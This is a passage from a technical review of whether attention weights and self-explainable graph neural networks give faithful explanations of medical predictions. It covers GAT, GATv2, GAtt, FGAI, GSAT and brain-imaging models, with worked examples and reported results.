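Several reviews of medical AI repeat these warnings. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, write that clinical papers often confuse attention weights with importance scores. A high weight on one moment in an EEG doesn't show that this moment caused the predicted depth of anaesthesia. Wang and colleagues still see value in weights that match known physiology, but such a match is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, recommend treating a high weight in a biological graph as a lead to investigate.

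*Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) describes a consensus among researchers who build graph models that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions. Yet *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) notes that several recent graph methods still use attention to make their models more interpretable. Much of the evidence comes from text classifiers. Only direct tests can show how biomedical graph models behave, but the arithmetic of a GAT layer shows that the same problems can occur.

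In this example, the patient has the same neighbours A, B and C, with the same attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, but their messages are now 0.1, 0.2 and 4.0. As before, the model adds up the weighted messages and predicts high risk if the sum is above 0.5. The last column gives the score after deleting the neighbour in that row and recomputing the softmax.

| Neighbour | Attention weight | Message | Weight × message | Share of score | Score without this neighbour |
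|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 14% | 1.22 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.2 | 0.049 | 10% | 0.56 |
| C | 0.090 | 4.0 | 0.360 | 76% | 0.13 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.476 | 100% | |

The neighbour with the lowest attention weight, C, contributes about 76% of the score. A doctor who looked only at the attention weights would probably ignore C and study A, which contributes 14%.

Deleting A raises the score from about 0.476 to about 1.22, even though A's own contribution is positive. A takes up two-thirds of the attention, which keeps C's large message from having much effect. Once A is gone, C's weight rises from 0.090 to 0.269. In general, if the score is $z$ and neighbour $k$ has weight $\alpha_k$ and message $m_k$, then deleting $k$ changes the score by

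$$z_{-k} - z = \frac{\alpha_k\,(z - m_k)}{1-\alpha_k}$$

Deleting a neighbour raises the score if the neighbour's message is below the current score and lowers it if the message is above. A's message of 0.1 is below 0.476, so deleting A raises the score. The attention weight affects the size of this change but not its direction.

In this example, the model predicts low risk, and deleting A would change the prediction to high risk. A doctor who follows the attention weights therefore finds a neighbour that matters, but would still need to look at C to find the source of the patient's risk. If C's message were 6 instead of 4, the score would be about 0.66 and the model would predict high risk. Deleting A would then raise the score to about 1.76, so the most attended neighbour would count against the prediction it appeared to explain. Liu and colleagues found this kind of error in text and image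 models.

The example also shows that different weights can lead to the same prediction. With the original messages, weights of 0 on A, 0.927 on B and 0.073 on C would again give a score of about 0.476, but an attention map would highlight B and omit A. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because a trained GAT might never produce those weights.

If all three messages are the same, say 0.7, the score is 0.7 whatever the weights are, and deleting any one neighbour doesn't change it. Similar messages may be common in patient graphs, especially if the edges are based on similarity in the same features that the model uses.

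One response is to include the message in the explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposed corrections, including one that accounts for the size of the vector that each weight multiplies. That would move C to the top of the ranking in this example. But size has no sign either, and weights multiplied by vector size had among the highest violation rates in the test by Liu and colleagues.

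### What a neighbour's weight leaves out

A patient with only one neighbour always gives that neighbour an attention weight of 1, because the softmax divides the neighbour's score by itself:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\exp(e_{ij})} = 1$$

If a node has only one neighbour, that neighbour's attention weight is 1 whether it is highly relevant or irrelevant. In a graph that links patients to symptoms, a patient's only recorded symptom would get full weight even if it were a mild cough. A self-loop avoids this by including the patient's own data in the normalisation, but the weight still measures only how the neighbour's score compares with the patient's own.

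The same problem affects larger neighbourhoods. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same attention weights as scores of −8, −9 and −10, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The weights add up to 1 even if the model gave all three neighbours very low scores. Weights are also hard to compare between patients with different numbers of neighbours. A weight of 0.2 is less than an equal share among three neighbours but twice an equal share among ten.

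Attention weights also rank neighbours rather than clinical features. *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (Chan, Girish et al., 2024) lists the GAT as a method that explains edges, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients explain node features. The features that led the model to give neighbour A a high weight may differ from the ones that affected the prediction. For example, a model could give A a high weight because of A's age and then predict high risk because of A's kidney function.

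Brain graphs make it harder to notice when an edge's attention weight reflects the sending region's features rather than the connection itself. Chan and colleagues reviewed 65 studies that used GNNs to classify psychiatric disorders from functional MRI. The most common node feature was a region's "connection profile", its correlations with every other region. Suppose such a model gives a high weight to the edge from the hippocampus to the frontal cortex. The message along that edge contains the hippocampus's correlations with the whole brain. The useful information might be its correlation with the amygdala, but the attention map would highlight the edge to the frontal cortex.

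Later layers make the weights even harder to interpret because they mix the information again. If the weight of 0.665 on A comes from a second layer, and the first layer gave A's own data a weight of only 0.2 when updating A, then A's data has a combined weight of 0.665 × 0.2, or about 0.133. The remaining 0.532 applies to data from A's neighbours. A map of the second layer's weights would still attribute the full 0.665 to A.

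In the experiments on text, attention was a much better guide when each vector represented one word than when a recurrent encoder had already combined the words, which suggests that this mixing matters in practice. When Serrano and Smith also tried an encoder that combines only nearby words, removing highly ranked items changed the label sooner than with the recurrent encoder. This suggests that the information was less spread out. By analogy, attention may be more reliable in the first layer of a GNN than in later ones, and in sparse graphs than in dense ones. The epilepsy maps by Mazurek and colleagues have neither advantage, because they show last-layer weights from a fully connected graph.

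Chan and colleagues write that a node with a higher attention weight may not contribute more to the final decision after a model's nonlinear steps. In a biological graph, a path from a drug to a disease may pass through a target protein and a pathway. Allemailem and colleagues point out that attention gives separate weights for neighbours at each step, but does not show which path led to the prediction.

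### One ranking for every patient

Each attention head in the original GAT ranks shared neighbours in the same order for every patient, because only the neighbour's part of the raw score affects the order. Brody and colleagues call this "static attention". It weakens the claim that attention provides an explanation specific to each patient. A doctor who sees neighbour A ranked first for one patient might conclude that A is especially similar to that patient, but A would rank first for any patient with the same neighbours. Averaging several heads can make the order differ between patients, because the spread of each head's weights depends on the patient.

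Brody and colleagues suggest that the original GAT's fixed ranking is sufficient when some nodes are more influential for everyone. In a patient graph, these might be people with unusually complete records. The ranking is a problem when the right neighbour depends on the patient, and using more heads may not solve it. In Brody and colleagues' letter-matching task, a GAT with eight heads learned the training examples but did poorly on new ones.

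GATv2 removes the restriction by applying the LeakyReLU between $W$ and $a$, as a small example shows. Let each patient's data be a single number, 1 for diabetes and 0 for no diabetes. Neighbour A has diabetes and neighbour B does not. In GATv2, the model can learn one row of $W$ that computes $h_i - h_j$ and another that computes $h_j - h_i$. If both entries of $a$ are −1 and LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, the raw score becomes

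$$e_{ij} = -\text{LeakyReLU}(h_i - h_j) - \text{LeakyReLU}(h_j - h_i) = -0.8\,|h_i - h_j|$$

The score is 0 when the two people have the same diabetes status and −0.8 when they differ. For a patient with diabetes, A therefore gets a weight of about 0.69 and B about 0.31, and these weights are swapped for a patient without diabetes. The original GAT would have to rank the same neighbour first for both patients.

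This flexibility has practical benefits. When Brody and colleagues added false edges to two standard datasets, GATv2 lost less accuracy than the original GAT. That could help with patient graphs, where some edges may exist only because of the cut-off an analyst chose. But on two tests of predicting missing edges, GraphSAGE, which has no attention, did better than both. As Wiegreffe and Pinter argued about the news tasks, attention weights are unlikely to explain much if a model can do as well without them.

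Brody and colleagues designed GATv2 to make more accurate predictions, and they did not test whether its weights explain those predictions. GATv2 could assign the same weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to the readmission patient's neighbours. If the neighbours' messages were 0.1, 0.2 and 4.0, C would still supply 76% of the score despite having the smallest weight.

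## The case for correcting attention before using it

Some researchers accept that raw attention weights can mislead but think the weights contain most of what an explanation needs. They attribute the problem to how people combine them or train the model. Proposed remedies include calculating better scores from a finished model's weights and changing the training so that the weights themselves become more reliable.

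### From attention weights to edge scores

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that researchers have underrated attention in GNNs because they usually just average each edge's weights over all layers. Their method, GAtt, instead follows the order of the model's calculation.

GAtt uses a computation tree, which shows how information reaches the target node, the one whose prediction needs explaining. The target is the root of the tree. The level below contains every node that sends the target a message in the last layer, including the target itself, because GAT layers have self-loops. The next level contains the nodes that send messages to those nodes in the second-to-last layer, and so on down to the input data.

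The same edge can appear in this tree more than once. In an example from the paper, a two-layer GAT makes a prediction for node 27, which has node 40 as a neighbour. In the last layer, node 40's message reaches node 27 directly, with an attention weight of 0.25. In the first layer, the message has a weight of 0.9 and becomes part of node 27's own vector. The last layer then gives that vector a weight of 0.25 through the self-loop, so only a quarter of it gets through. GAtt multiplies the weights along each route and adds the results:

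$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

In general, for a model with $L$ layers and a target node $v$, the score of the edge from node $j$ to node $i$ is

$$\phi^{v}_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \left[A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(m+1)}\right]_{vi}\,\alpha^{(m)}_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the edge's attention weight in layer $m$. The product of matrices adds up all the routes from node $i$ to the target through the later layers. In the last layer, the edge counts only if it leads straight to the target, because no layers follow it.

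GAtt's scores for all edges, including self-loops, add up to the number of layers rather than 1, so an edge with a score of 0.475 does not account for 47.5% of the prediction. U-GAT, the COVID-19 model, also multiplies weights across layers, but it uses the product to score earlier patients rather than edges.

Plain averaging would give the edge from node 40 a score of 0.575, which is close to GAtt's score. Averaging is less accurate for distant edges. Suppose the edge from node 70 to node 40 has a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average is 0.9, so it would rank above the edge from node 40 to node 27. But node 70's last-layer message reaches node 40 too late to affect node 27. Only its first-layer message can affect node 27, so GAtt gives the edge a score of 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225.

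Like attention weights, GAtt scores are the same every time for a given model and input, and they are fairly fast to compute. On a large citation network, GAtt took about 15 minutes to score the edges for 10,000 nodes, while GNNExplainer took more than eight hours.

### How well the corrected scores work

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues picked 100 target nodes in each dataset and weakened the edges that could affect them, one at a time. They measured how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell and whether the prediction changed. If an explanation is faithful, weakening its highest-scoring edges should have the largest effects.

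They also used an artificial dataset called Infection, a random network of 5,000 nodes in which a few are infected. The model has to predict how many steps each node is from the nearest infected one, and the correct explanation is the path between them. For two of the tests, the researchers reported the AUROC, which is 1 when the scores separate the edges perfectly and 0.5 when they do no better than chance.

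| Test | GAT: GAtt | GAT: average | GATv2: GAtt | GATv2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, two layers: correlation with fall in confidence | 0.847 | 0.176 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| Cora, two layers: AUROC for a changed prediction | 0.976 | 0.725 | 0.962 | 0.623 |
| Infection, three layers: AUROC for edges on the correct path | 0.998 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.472 |

On all seven real datasets in this test, GAtt beat averaging for the two-layer GAT, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.88, compared with 0.08 to 0.37 for averaging. On Infection, it also did better than integrated gradients (0.947) and GNNExplainer (0.927).

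Shin and colleagues also tested simpler versions of GAtt to find out which part of the calculation matters. One version sums an edge's weights across the computation tree without multiplying them by later weights. It still reached a correlation of 0.771 on Cora with a two-layer GAT, so most of the gain over averaging came from using the tree. Multiplication mattered more with three layers, where the correlation was 0.862 with it and 0.639 without it.

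The results for GATv2 are much less encouraging. GAtt could still pick out the few edges that changed a prediction, but its scores correlated only weakly with how far the confidence fell, reaching at most 0.27 on any dataset. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to the original GAT's fixed ranking of neighbours, which makes its weights more predictable. If they are right, the correction works best for the model whose weights are least able to adapt to each patient.

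On the Infection task, the three-layer GATv2 classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 92.7% for the GAT, but its attention was a worse guide to the infection path. A model can evidently solve a task almost perfectly without concentrating its attention on the evidence that defines the right answer.

None of these tests involved diagnosis. Four of the seven real datasets are citation networks, and the other three are university web pages. The closest to medicine was a separate set of hospital contact networks, in which the model had to tell doctors from nurses. On these networks, GAtt predicted changes in the output only slightly better than averaging did, with an AUROC of 0.601 against 0.574.

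Most of the experiments also used a single attention head. On one citation dataset, the correlation for a three-layer GAT fell from 0.849 with one head to 0.598 with eight, although the number of heads made little difference with two layers. The strong results for the single-head GAT are therefore a poor guide to how GAtt would perform on a multi-head GATv2 such as Mazurek and colleagues' epilepsy model.

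### What the correction leaves out

GAtt combines attention weights but does not use the content of the messages. In a one-layer model there is nothing to multiply, so its scores are the attention weights. In the earlier example, GAtt would still rank neighbour C last, even though C supplied 76% of the score. Like the weights, GAtt's scores have no sign.

The same limit applies to attention rollout, a method that multiplies attention matrices in transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes the result as a record of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal vectors change. Relevance propagation goes further by passing the output score backwards through the attention layers and the other parts of the network, keeping the total constant at each layer (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*,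 2026). But it is less simple than reading an explanation from the attention weights alone.

The faithfulness test has a related weakness. Shin and colleagues weakened an edge by setting its raw score to zero before the softmax. They chose this over deleting the edge because deletion can produce graphs unlike any in the training data. But the edge still keeps some weight, and the size of the change depends on its original raw score.

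The table below shows how this works in the example with messages of 0.1, 0.2 and 4.0 and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model's score starts at 0.476, and each entry gives the score after one change.

| Neighbour | Attention weight | Edge deleted | Message blocked, weights kept | Raw score set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 1.22 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

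C's raw score is already zero, so the test leaves it unchanged and records no effect for the neighbour that supplies most of the score. A's raw score is the highest, so the test changes it the most. Since the raw score also determines the attention weight, part of the correlation between GAtt and the fall in confidence may come from the design of the test. GAtt still has an advantage over averaging, because both methods were evaluated with the same test, but the figure of 0.847 is hard to interpret by itself.

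Even the choice between the other two changes matters. Deleting A's edge raises the score to 1.22, whereas blocking A's message without changing the weights lowers it to 0.41. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, compared these two kinds of removal in trained models, including GATv2. They ranked the edges for each kind of removal with a version of integrated gradients, then scored both rankings under both kinds. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and model, the comparison between the rankings depended on the kind of removal used to score them. A faithfulness score for an attention map therefore means little unless the paper states how the researchers removed the edges.

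### Training for stable attention

GAtt leaves the trained model as it is, but Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) change the attention itself in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*. They found that adding a few edges or nodes to a graph could alter both a GAT's predictions and its ranking of neighbours. That would be a concern in a patient graph, where new patients keep arriving.

Their method, Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI), replaces the ordinary attention weights $w$ with new weights $\tilde{w}$ that must have four properties:

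- **Similar explanation.** The neighbours with the highest new weights are mostly the same as those with the highest ordinary weights.
- **Stable explanation.** These top neighbours stay mostly the same when someone adds a small amount of noise to the new weights.
- **Similar prediction.** The model's output with the new weights is close to its output with the ordinary ones.
- **Stable prediction.** The output changes little when someone adds noise to the new weights.

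The first two properties depend on the overlap between two lists of top neighbours. If $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ neighbours with the highest weights in $x$, the overlap is

$$V_k(x, x') = \frac{1}{k}\,\left|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')\right|$$

An overlap of 1 means that the lists contain the same neighbours, but the predictions may still differ. Hu and colleagues give the example of weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which rank three neighbours in the same order as weights of 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049 but could lead to a very different output. They therefore added separate conditions for the prediction.

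Training turns the four properties into four penalties:

$$\min_{\tilde{w}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D(y_{\tilde{w}}, y_w) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{k_1}(w, \tilde{w}) + \lambda_2 \max_{\|\delta\| \le R} D(y_{\tilde{w}}, y_{\tilde{w}+\delta}) + \lambda_3 \max_{\|\rho\| \le R} \mathcal{L}_{k_2}(\tilde{w}, \tilde{w}+\rho)\Big]$$

In this formula, $y$ is the model's output when it uses the weights in the subscript, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. $\mathcal{L}_k$ measures how far two sets of weights differ on their top $k$ neighbours. It replaces the overlap, which changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the importance of each penalty.

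Because of the two "max" terms, each step of the procedure first searches for the noise, up to size $R$, that does the most damage to the output or to the list of top neighbours. It then adjusts the weights to limit that damage. Hu and colleagues apply the noise to the attention weights rather than the graph because they reason that any change in the graph will show up as a change in attention.

They tested FGAI on networks of products, co-authors and scientific papers, and compared it with adversarial training, a general method for making models more robust. The table gives the F1 score before and after they added edges and nodes to the graph.

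| Model | Training | Amazon photo products: before | After | arXiv papers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| GAT | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GAT | FGAI | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GATv2 | Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GATv2 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| GATv2 | FGAI | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

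FGAI almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. On the product network, it also reduced the shift in the GAT's attention weights by about four-fifths. Adversarial training achieved nearly the same reduction there without penalizing changes in the explanation, but it protected accuracy less well on the co-author networks.

Hu and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly by deleting up to half of the edges, starting with either the highest or the lowest attention weights, and counting how many predictions stayed correct. On the original graphs, deleting high-attention edges did more harm than deleting low-attention ones, but this held about equally for ordinary attention and FGAI. The two methods differed after the researchers altered the graphs. On the altered product network, deleting low-attention edges made the ordinary GAT more accurate, so some of those edges must have been harming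 its predictions. With FGAI, the high-attention edges remained more important.

These results show that FGAI makes a model more robust and keeps its attention useful when someone tampers with the graph, but they do not establish that its weights explain the predictions. A ranking of a patient's neighbours by age would stay the same however much noise was added to the attention weights, yet it would not show how the model reached its prediction. Some methods in Nerini and colleagues' tests were likewise stable but unfaithful.

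FGAI's first property can preserve a mistake. In the example with neighbour C, the two highest attention weights belong to A and B. If $k$ is 2, the training rewards new weights that keep A and B at the top and leave out C, which contributes most of the score. The third property does not prevent this, because different weights can produce the same output.

An explanation should also change when the basis for a prediction changes. If an extra edge turns a prediction from low risk to high risk, a faithful explanation should reflect what caused the change. The ordinary GAT's predictions collapsed when Hu and colleagues altered the graphs, so some of the instability in its attention may have accurately reflected changes in the model. FGAI avoids this problem by stabilising the predictions as well, which is itself valuable in a clinic. But it is mainly an improvement to the model, and the resulting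 weights still need to be tested for faithfulness on the kind of data where doctors would use them.

### Training for concentrated attention

If a model spreads its attention over many neighbours, it is hard to tell which of them mattered. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) tried to solve this by training models to focus on fewer neighbours. Their models controlled teams of three to five simulated robots. Each robot was a node, and a single GATv2 layer determined how much each robot used the others' messages.

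The researchers added a penalty for the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when the weights are nearly equal and low when one neighbour gets almost everything:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

The readmission patient's weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have an entropy of about 0.83. Equal weights would have an entropy of about 1.10, and weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 would have an entropy of about 0.38.

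Kailas and colleagues compared attention with two post-hoc methods, GNNExplainer and GraphMask, on three tasks: navigating to a goal, passing through a narrow gap and searching for a landmark. They measured whether each explanation was necessary and sufficient for the robots' actions. Without the penalty, GNNExplainer did best on a combined score for necessity and sufficiency, and neither it nor attention consistently led on a separate measure of unfaithfulness. With the penalty, attention became the best of the three explanations on both measures, while the results for GNNExplainer were mixed. The robots performed their tasks about as well with the penalty as without it, though with some variation. The success rate rose from 80% to 90% in the five-robot navigation task and fell from 92% to 87% in the three-robot search.

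There is good reason to expect some improvement from the penalty. When a neighbour's weight is close to zero, its message can hardly affect a one-layer model unless the message is very large. The penalty therefore brings the model's behaviour closer to what the attention map shows. Pandey and Vashisht's experiments with concentrated attention also support this.

The measures of faithfulness may exaggerate the gain, however. To test an attention explanation, Kailas and colleagues gave each edge a strength equal to its attention weight and ran the model on the resulting graph. If a robot's attention were split equally among three others, this would cut each edge to a third of its strength. The output could then change a lot, even if equal weights correctly described what the model did. Concentrated weights avoid the problem because the main edge stays close to full strength. The choice of measure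 matters in general. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found that explanations could do well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another.

It is also unclear whether the penalty would harm medical models. It would probably do little harm where one or two neighbours provide most of the evidence, as when a family graph contains a single informative relative. U-GAT, however, draws on several similar patients. A strong penalty could make such a model easier to explain by making it depend on one earlier patient, who may have recovered or died for reasons that do not apply to the new patient.

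## The case for models that select their own evidence

GAtt, FGAI and the entropy penalty all rely on attention to explain predictions. Other researchers prefer to build GNNs that first select part of the graph and then predict only from that part, so the selection serves as the explanation. If this works as intended, a doctor who sees the selection sees all the evidence the model used.

These self-explainable GNNs have two components. A selector $e$ takes the whole graph $G$ and returns a part of it, and a classifier $g$ makes the prediction from that part:

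$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

For the readmission patient, the selector might keep neighbour A and drop B and C, and the classifier would then predict high risk from A alone. The two components learn together from the known outcomes, and nobody has to mark the correct evidence in advance.

Training has to push the model to leave out parts of the graph, because keeping the whole graph is the safest way to predict well. SMGNN, one of the simpler models, penalizes the size of the selection, while others limit how much information the selection can contain. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also counts the ordinary GAT as a self-explainable model, but one trained only for accuracy.

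### How GSAT learns its selection

Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), one of the best-known self-explainable models, in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. They object to ordinary graph attention because it produces several weights for every edge, with no obvious way to combine them. They object to post-hoc methods because these give partial graphs to a model that was trained on whole ones. On a dataset of molecules, some post-hoc methods found the right chemical groups early in fitting and then lost them as it continued, so a user who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell when to stop.

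GSAT starts by running a GNN on the whole graph. For each edge, a small network then turns the vectors of the two end nodes into a probability $p_{uv}$. In every round of training, the model keeps the edge with that probability and otherwise drops it. The same GNN then runs on the thinned graph and makes the prediction. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_{(u,v)} c(p_{uv}), \qquad c(p) = (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r} + p\ln\frac{p}{r}$$

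Here $c$ is the penalty on one edge, and the constant $r$ is usually 0.7. The penalty is zero for an edge with a probability of 0.7, about 0.36 for a probability of 1, and about 1.20 for a probability of 0. If the prediction error had no influence, every edge would therefore be missing from 30% of the training rounds.

For the readmission patient, the prediction is high risk whenever edge A is present and low risk whenever it is missing, regardless of B and C. If A's probability stayed at 0.7, the model would get this patient wrong in 30% of rounds, so training raises it towards 1 despite the penalty. Dropping B or C doesn't change the prediction, so their probabilities stay near 0.7. After training, the user ranks the edges by probability and treats those close to 1 as the explanation.

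A size penalty would instead push B and C towards zero, which favours small explanations. Miao and colleagues did not want to assume that explanations are small, because the relevant part of a molecule can be a single atom or a long chain, and a molecule may have several such parts in different places.

However, GSAT is only loosely a model that predicts from the evidence it shows, because it adds noise to the rest of the graph instead of hiding it. An edge with a probability of 0.7 is not part of the explanation, but the classifier still receives it most of the time during training.

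Miao and colleagues compared GSAT's explanations with known answers, such as the chemical groups that make a molecule likely to cause mutations. On these molecules, GSAT's scores had an AUROC of 0.996, while GNNExplainer and two other post-hoc methods scored between 0.61 and 0.62. Selecting evidence barely lowered performance on a separate molecular benchmark, where the same GNN scored 0.765 with GSAT and 0.767 without it. On artificial data with misleading correlations, GSAT raised accuracy from 40% to 53%. When the researchers replaced the random dropping with fixed weights between 0 and 1, the explanations got much worse, which they take as a further sign that ordinary attention may be hard to interpret.

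They also proved that if one part of the graph and the label determine each other, selecting exactly that part optimizes their information objective. The proof doesn't rule out other selections that do equally well.

### Selection in brain models

Medical researchers have used built-in importance scores other than attention for several years, mostly on brain graphs. *The Combination of a Graph Neural Network Technique and Brain Imaging*, a review of GNNs for neurological disorders, lists attention, class activation maps, and pooling scores as the three main sources of explanations. A pooling score determines which nodes a model keeps when it shrinks the graph.

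Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BrainGNN*, used pooling scores to classify people with and without autism from functional MRI. They also applied the model to scans from the Human Connectome Project to identify which task a person was doing. If $h_i$ is the vector for brain region $i$ and $w$ is a vector that the model learns, the region's score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{\top} w}{\|w\|}$$

The model standardises the scores within each person and keeps only the $k$ regions with the highest scores. It also scales each remaining region's vector according to its score, so a region that scores just high enough to be kept counts for less.

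These scores are more useful than attention weights for finding the brain regions involved in a disease, because they belong to regions rather than connections. Training also pushes the scores of kept and removed regions apart, which makes the cut-off less arbitrary. A separate training term makes scores more alike across people. Researchers can give this term a low weight to get individual explanations or a high weight to get a pattern for the group. With a high weight, agreement between patients is weak evidence of a shared disease process, because training rewarded that agreement.

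But removing a region doesn't remove all of its data. BrainGNN runs a round of message passing before each selection, so the neighbours of a removed region already contain some of its information. The model could drop the hippocampus and still use hippocampal activity through the regions connected to it. Li and colleagues support their explanations mainly by showing that they match earlier brain imaging research, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible.

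Researchers still interpret selections this way. *Hierarchical sparse spatiotemporal graph neural network for brain graph classification* describes a model for diagnosing autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The model starts with 200 brain regions and removes the less useful ones. The researchers counted how often it kept each region in the test data and named the five it kept most often as important for diagnosis.

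Cui, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *BrainNNExplainer*, took a different approach, with one selection for everybody. They reasoned that people with the same disease probably share patterns of brain connections. Their model learns a single mask $M$ with one number for each connection, and uses it to scale the connection strengths $W$ of every person in the dataset:

$$W' = W \odot \text{sigmoid}(M)$$

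The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each connection strength by its own mask value, which lies between 0 and 1. The researchers first train a GNN on the original brain graphs, then freeze it and learn the mask, and finally train the GNN again on the masked graphs. The last step makes the mask part of the model that produces the final predictions, whereas a post-hoc mask would leave the model unchanged.

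They tested it on 70 people, half of them with HIV, and on 97 people, 52 of them with bipolar disorder. The mask raised accuracy from 74.3% to 77.1% for HIV and from 71.1% to 75.6% for bipolar disorder. An ordinary GAT scored 68.6% for HIV and 61.3% for bipolar disorder. But each HIV test set contained only about seven people, so over five runs the improvement for HIV amounts to one more correct prediction out of 35.

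Cui and colleagues also compared the masked brain graph of a patient with HIV with that of a healthy person. The patient had fewer connections within the default mode network, a group of regions most active at rest, which fits earlier research on HIV. Since both people have the same mask, the difference between their graphs comes from their scans. The mask shows which connections the model emphasises in general, but not why it classified one person as ill.

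A low mask value doesn't fully block a connection either. In this model, the message from one region to another depends on both regions' vectors as well as the connection strength, so information can still pass when the strength is close to zero. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Connectome-Based Brain Disorder Analysis* (2022) proposes a shared mask and still prefers it to attention weights, whose use as explanations it describes as a known problem.

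### How a selection can encode the answer

An early test cast doubt on the idea that self-explainable models are faithful by design. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) compared several models' explanations with equally large random parts of the graph. On a dataset recording which molecules can cross from the blood into the brain, explanations from a model called GISST did worse on average than random ones, both when the model received only the explanation and when it received only the rest of the graph. Explanations from another model, PIGNN+P, did clearly better than random ones on these molecules but worse on an artificial dataset.

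*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) identifies a reason why models that select their own evidence can fail completely. The selector has to process the whole graph before it selects what to show, so it can compute the answer itself and pass it to the classifier through an irrelevant node.

Their example is a set of graphs made of red and blue nodes. The correct answer is "yes" if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and "no" otherwise. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have no connections and no bearing on the answer. The selector and classifier could follow these rules:

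| Graph | Node the selector shows | Classifier's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| At least as many red nodes as blue | Green | No |
| More blue nodes than red | Violet | Yes |

This model is always right, and its classifier uses only the node that the user sees. But the selector does the counting, and the explanation includes no red or blue nodes. A user would conclude that green nodes cause a "no" and violet nodes a "yes". Another model could swap the two colours and be just as accurate.

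The theorem generalises this example. Suppose every graph in a dataset contains the same irrelevant nodes, at least one for each possible answer, and the selector treats each node as either fully relevant or irrelevant. Then a model that uses these nodes as a code can achieve the lowest possible training loss, averaged over all the data. Azzolin and colleagues proved this for five self-explainable models, including GSAT and SMGNN.

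Pressure for short explanations can even favour the code. Suppose a graph has 40 red nodes and 30 blue ones. An explanation that guarantees the answer "no" must include at least 30 red nodes, since with fewer the blue nodes could still outnumber them. In the version of GSAT that the theorem covers, each fully relevant node adds the same penalty, so showing 30 red nodes incurs 30 times the penalty of showing the green node.

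The result is compatible with the proof by Miao and colleagues that the right part of the graph achieves the best value of their objective. The green and violet nodes can achieve the same value, because the code they form also predicts the label perfectly and contains no other information about the graph.

The theorem shows that a model can fail this way without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show how often training produces this failure. Its conditions are also strict, although an extended version covers larger irrelevant parts that appear in only some of the graphs.

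Brain graphs nearly meet the theorem's conditions, because everyone's graph contains the same regions. The regions' measurements differ between people, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly, but a selector that chooses regions separately for each person could still encode a diagnosis in its choice. BrainNNExplainer avoids this particular problem by using the same mask for every patient, which can't encode any one patient's diagnosis.

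### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues then trained several models in the usual way to see whether the problem arises in practice. They adjusted the settings to favour short explanations without losing much accuracy. The table shows how many explanations they rejected because the prediction could change when parts of the graph outside the explanation changed.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | What the explanations showed in example runs |
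|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100% | 59.3% | Roughly one red or one blue node |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes for "no", nothing for "yes" |
| Images of digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
| Images of digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Common atoms |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Common atoms |
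| Short texts | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole text |
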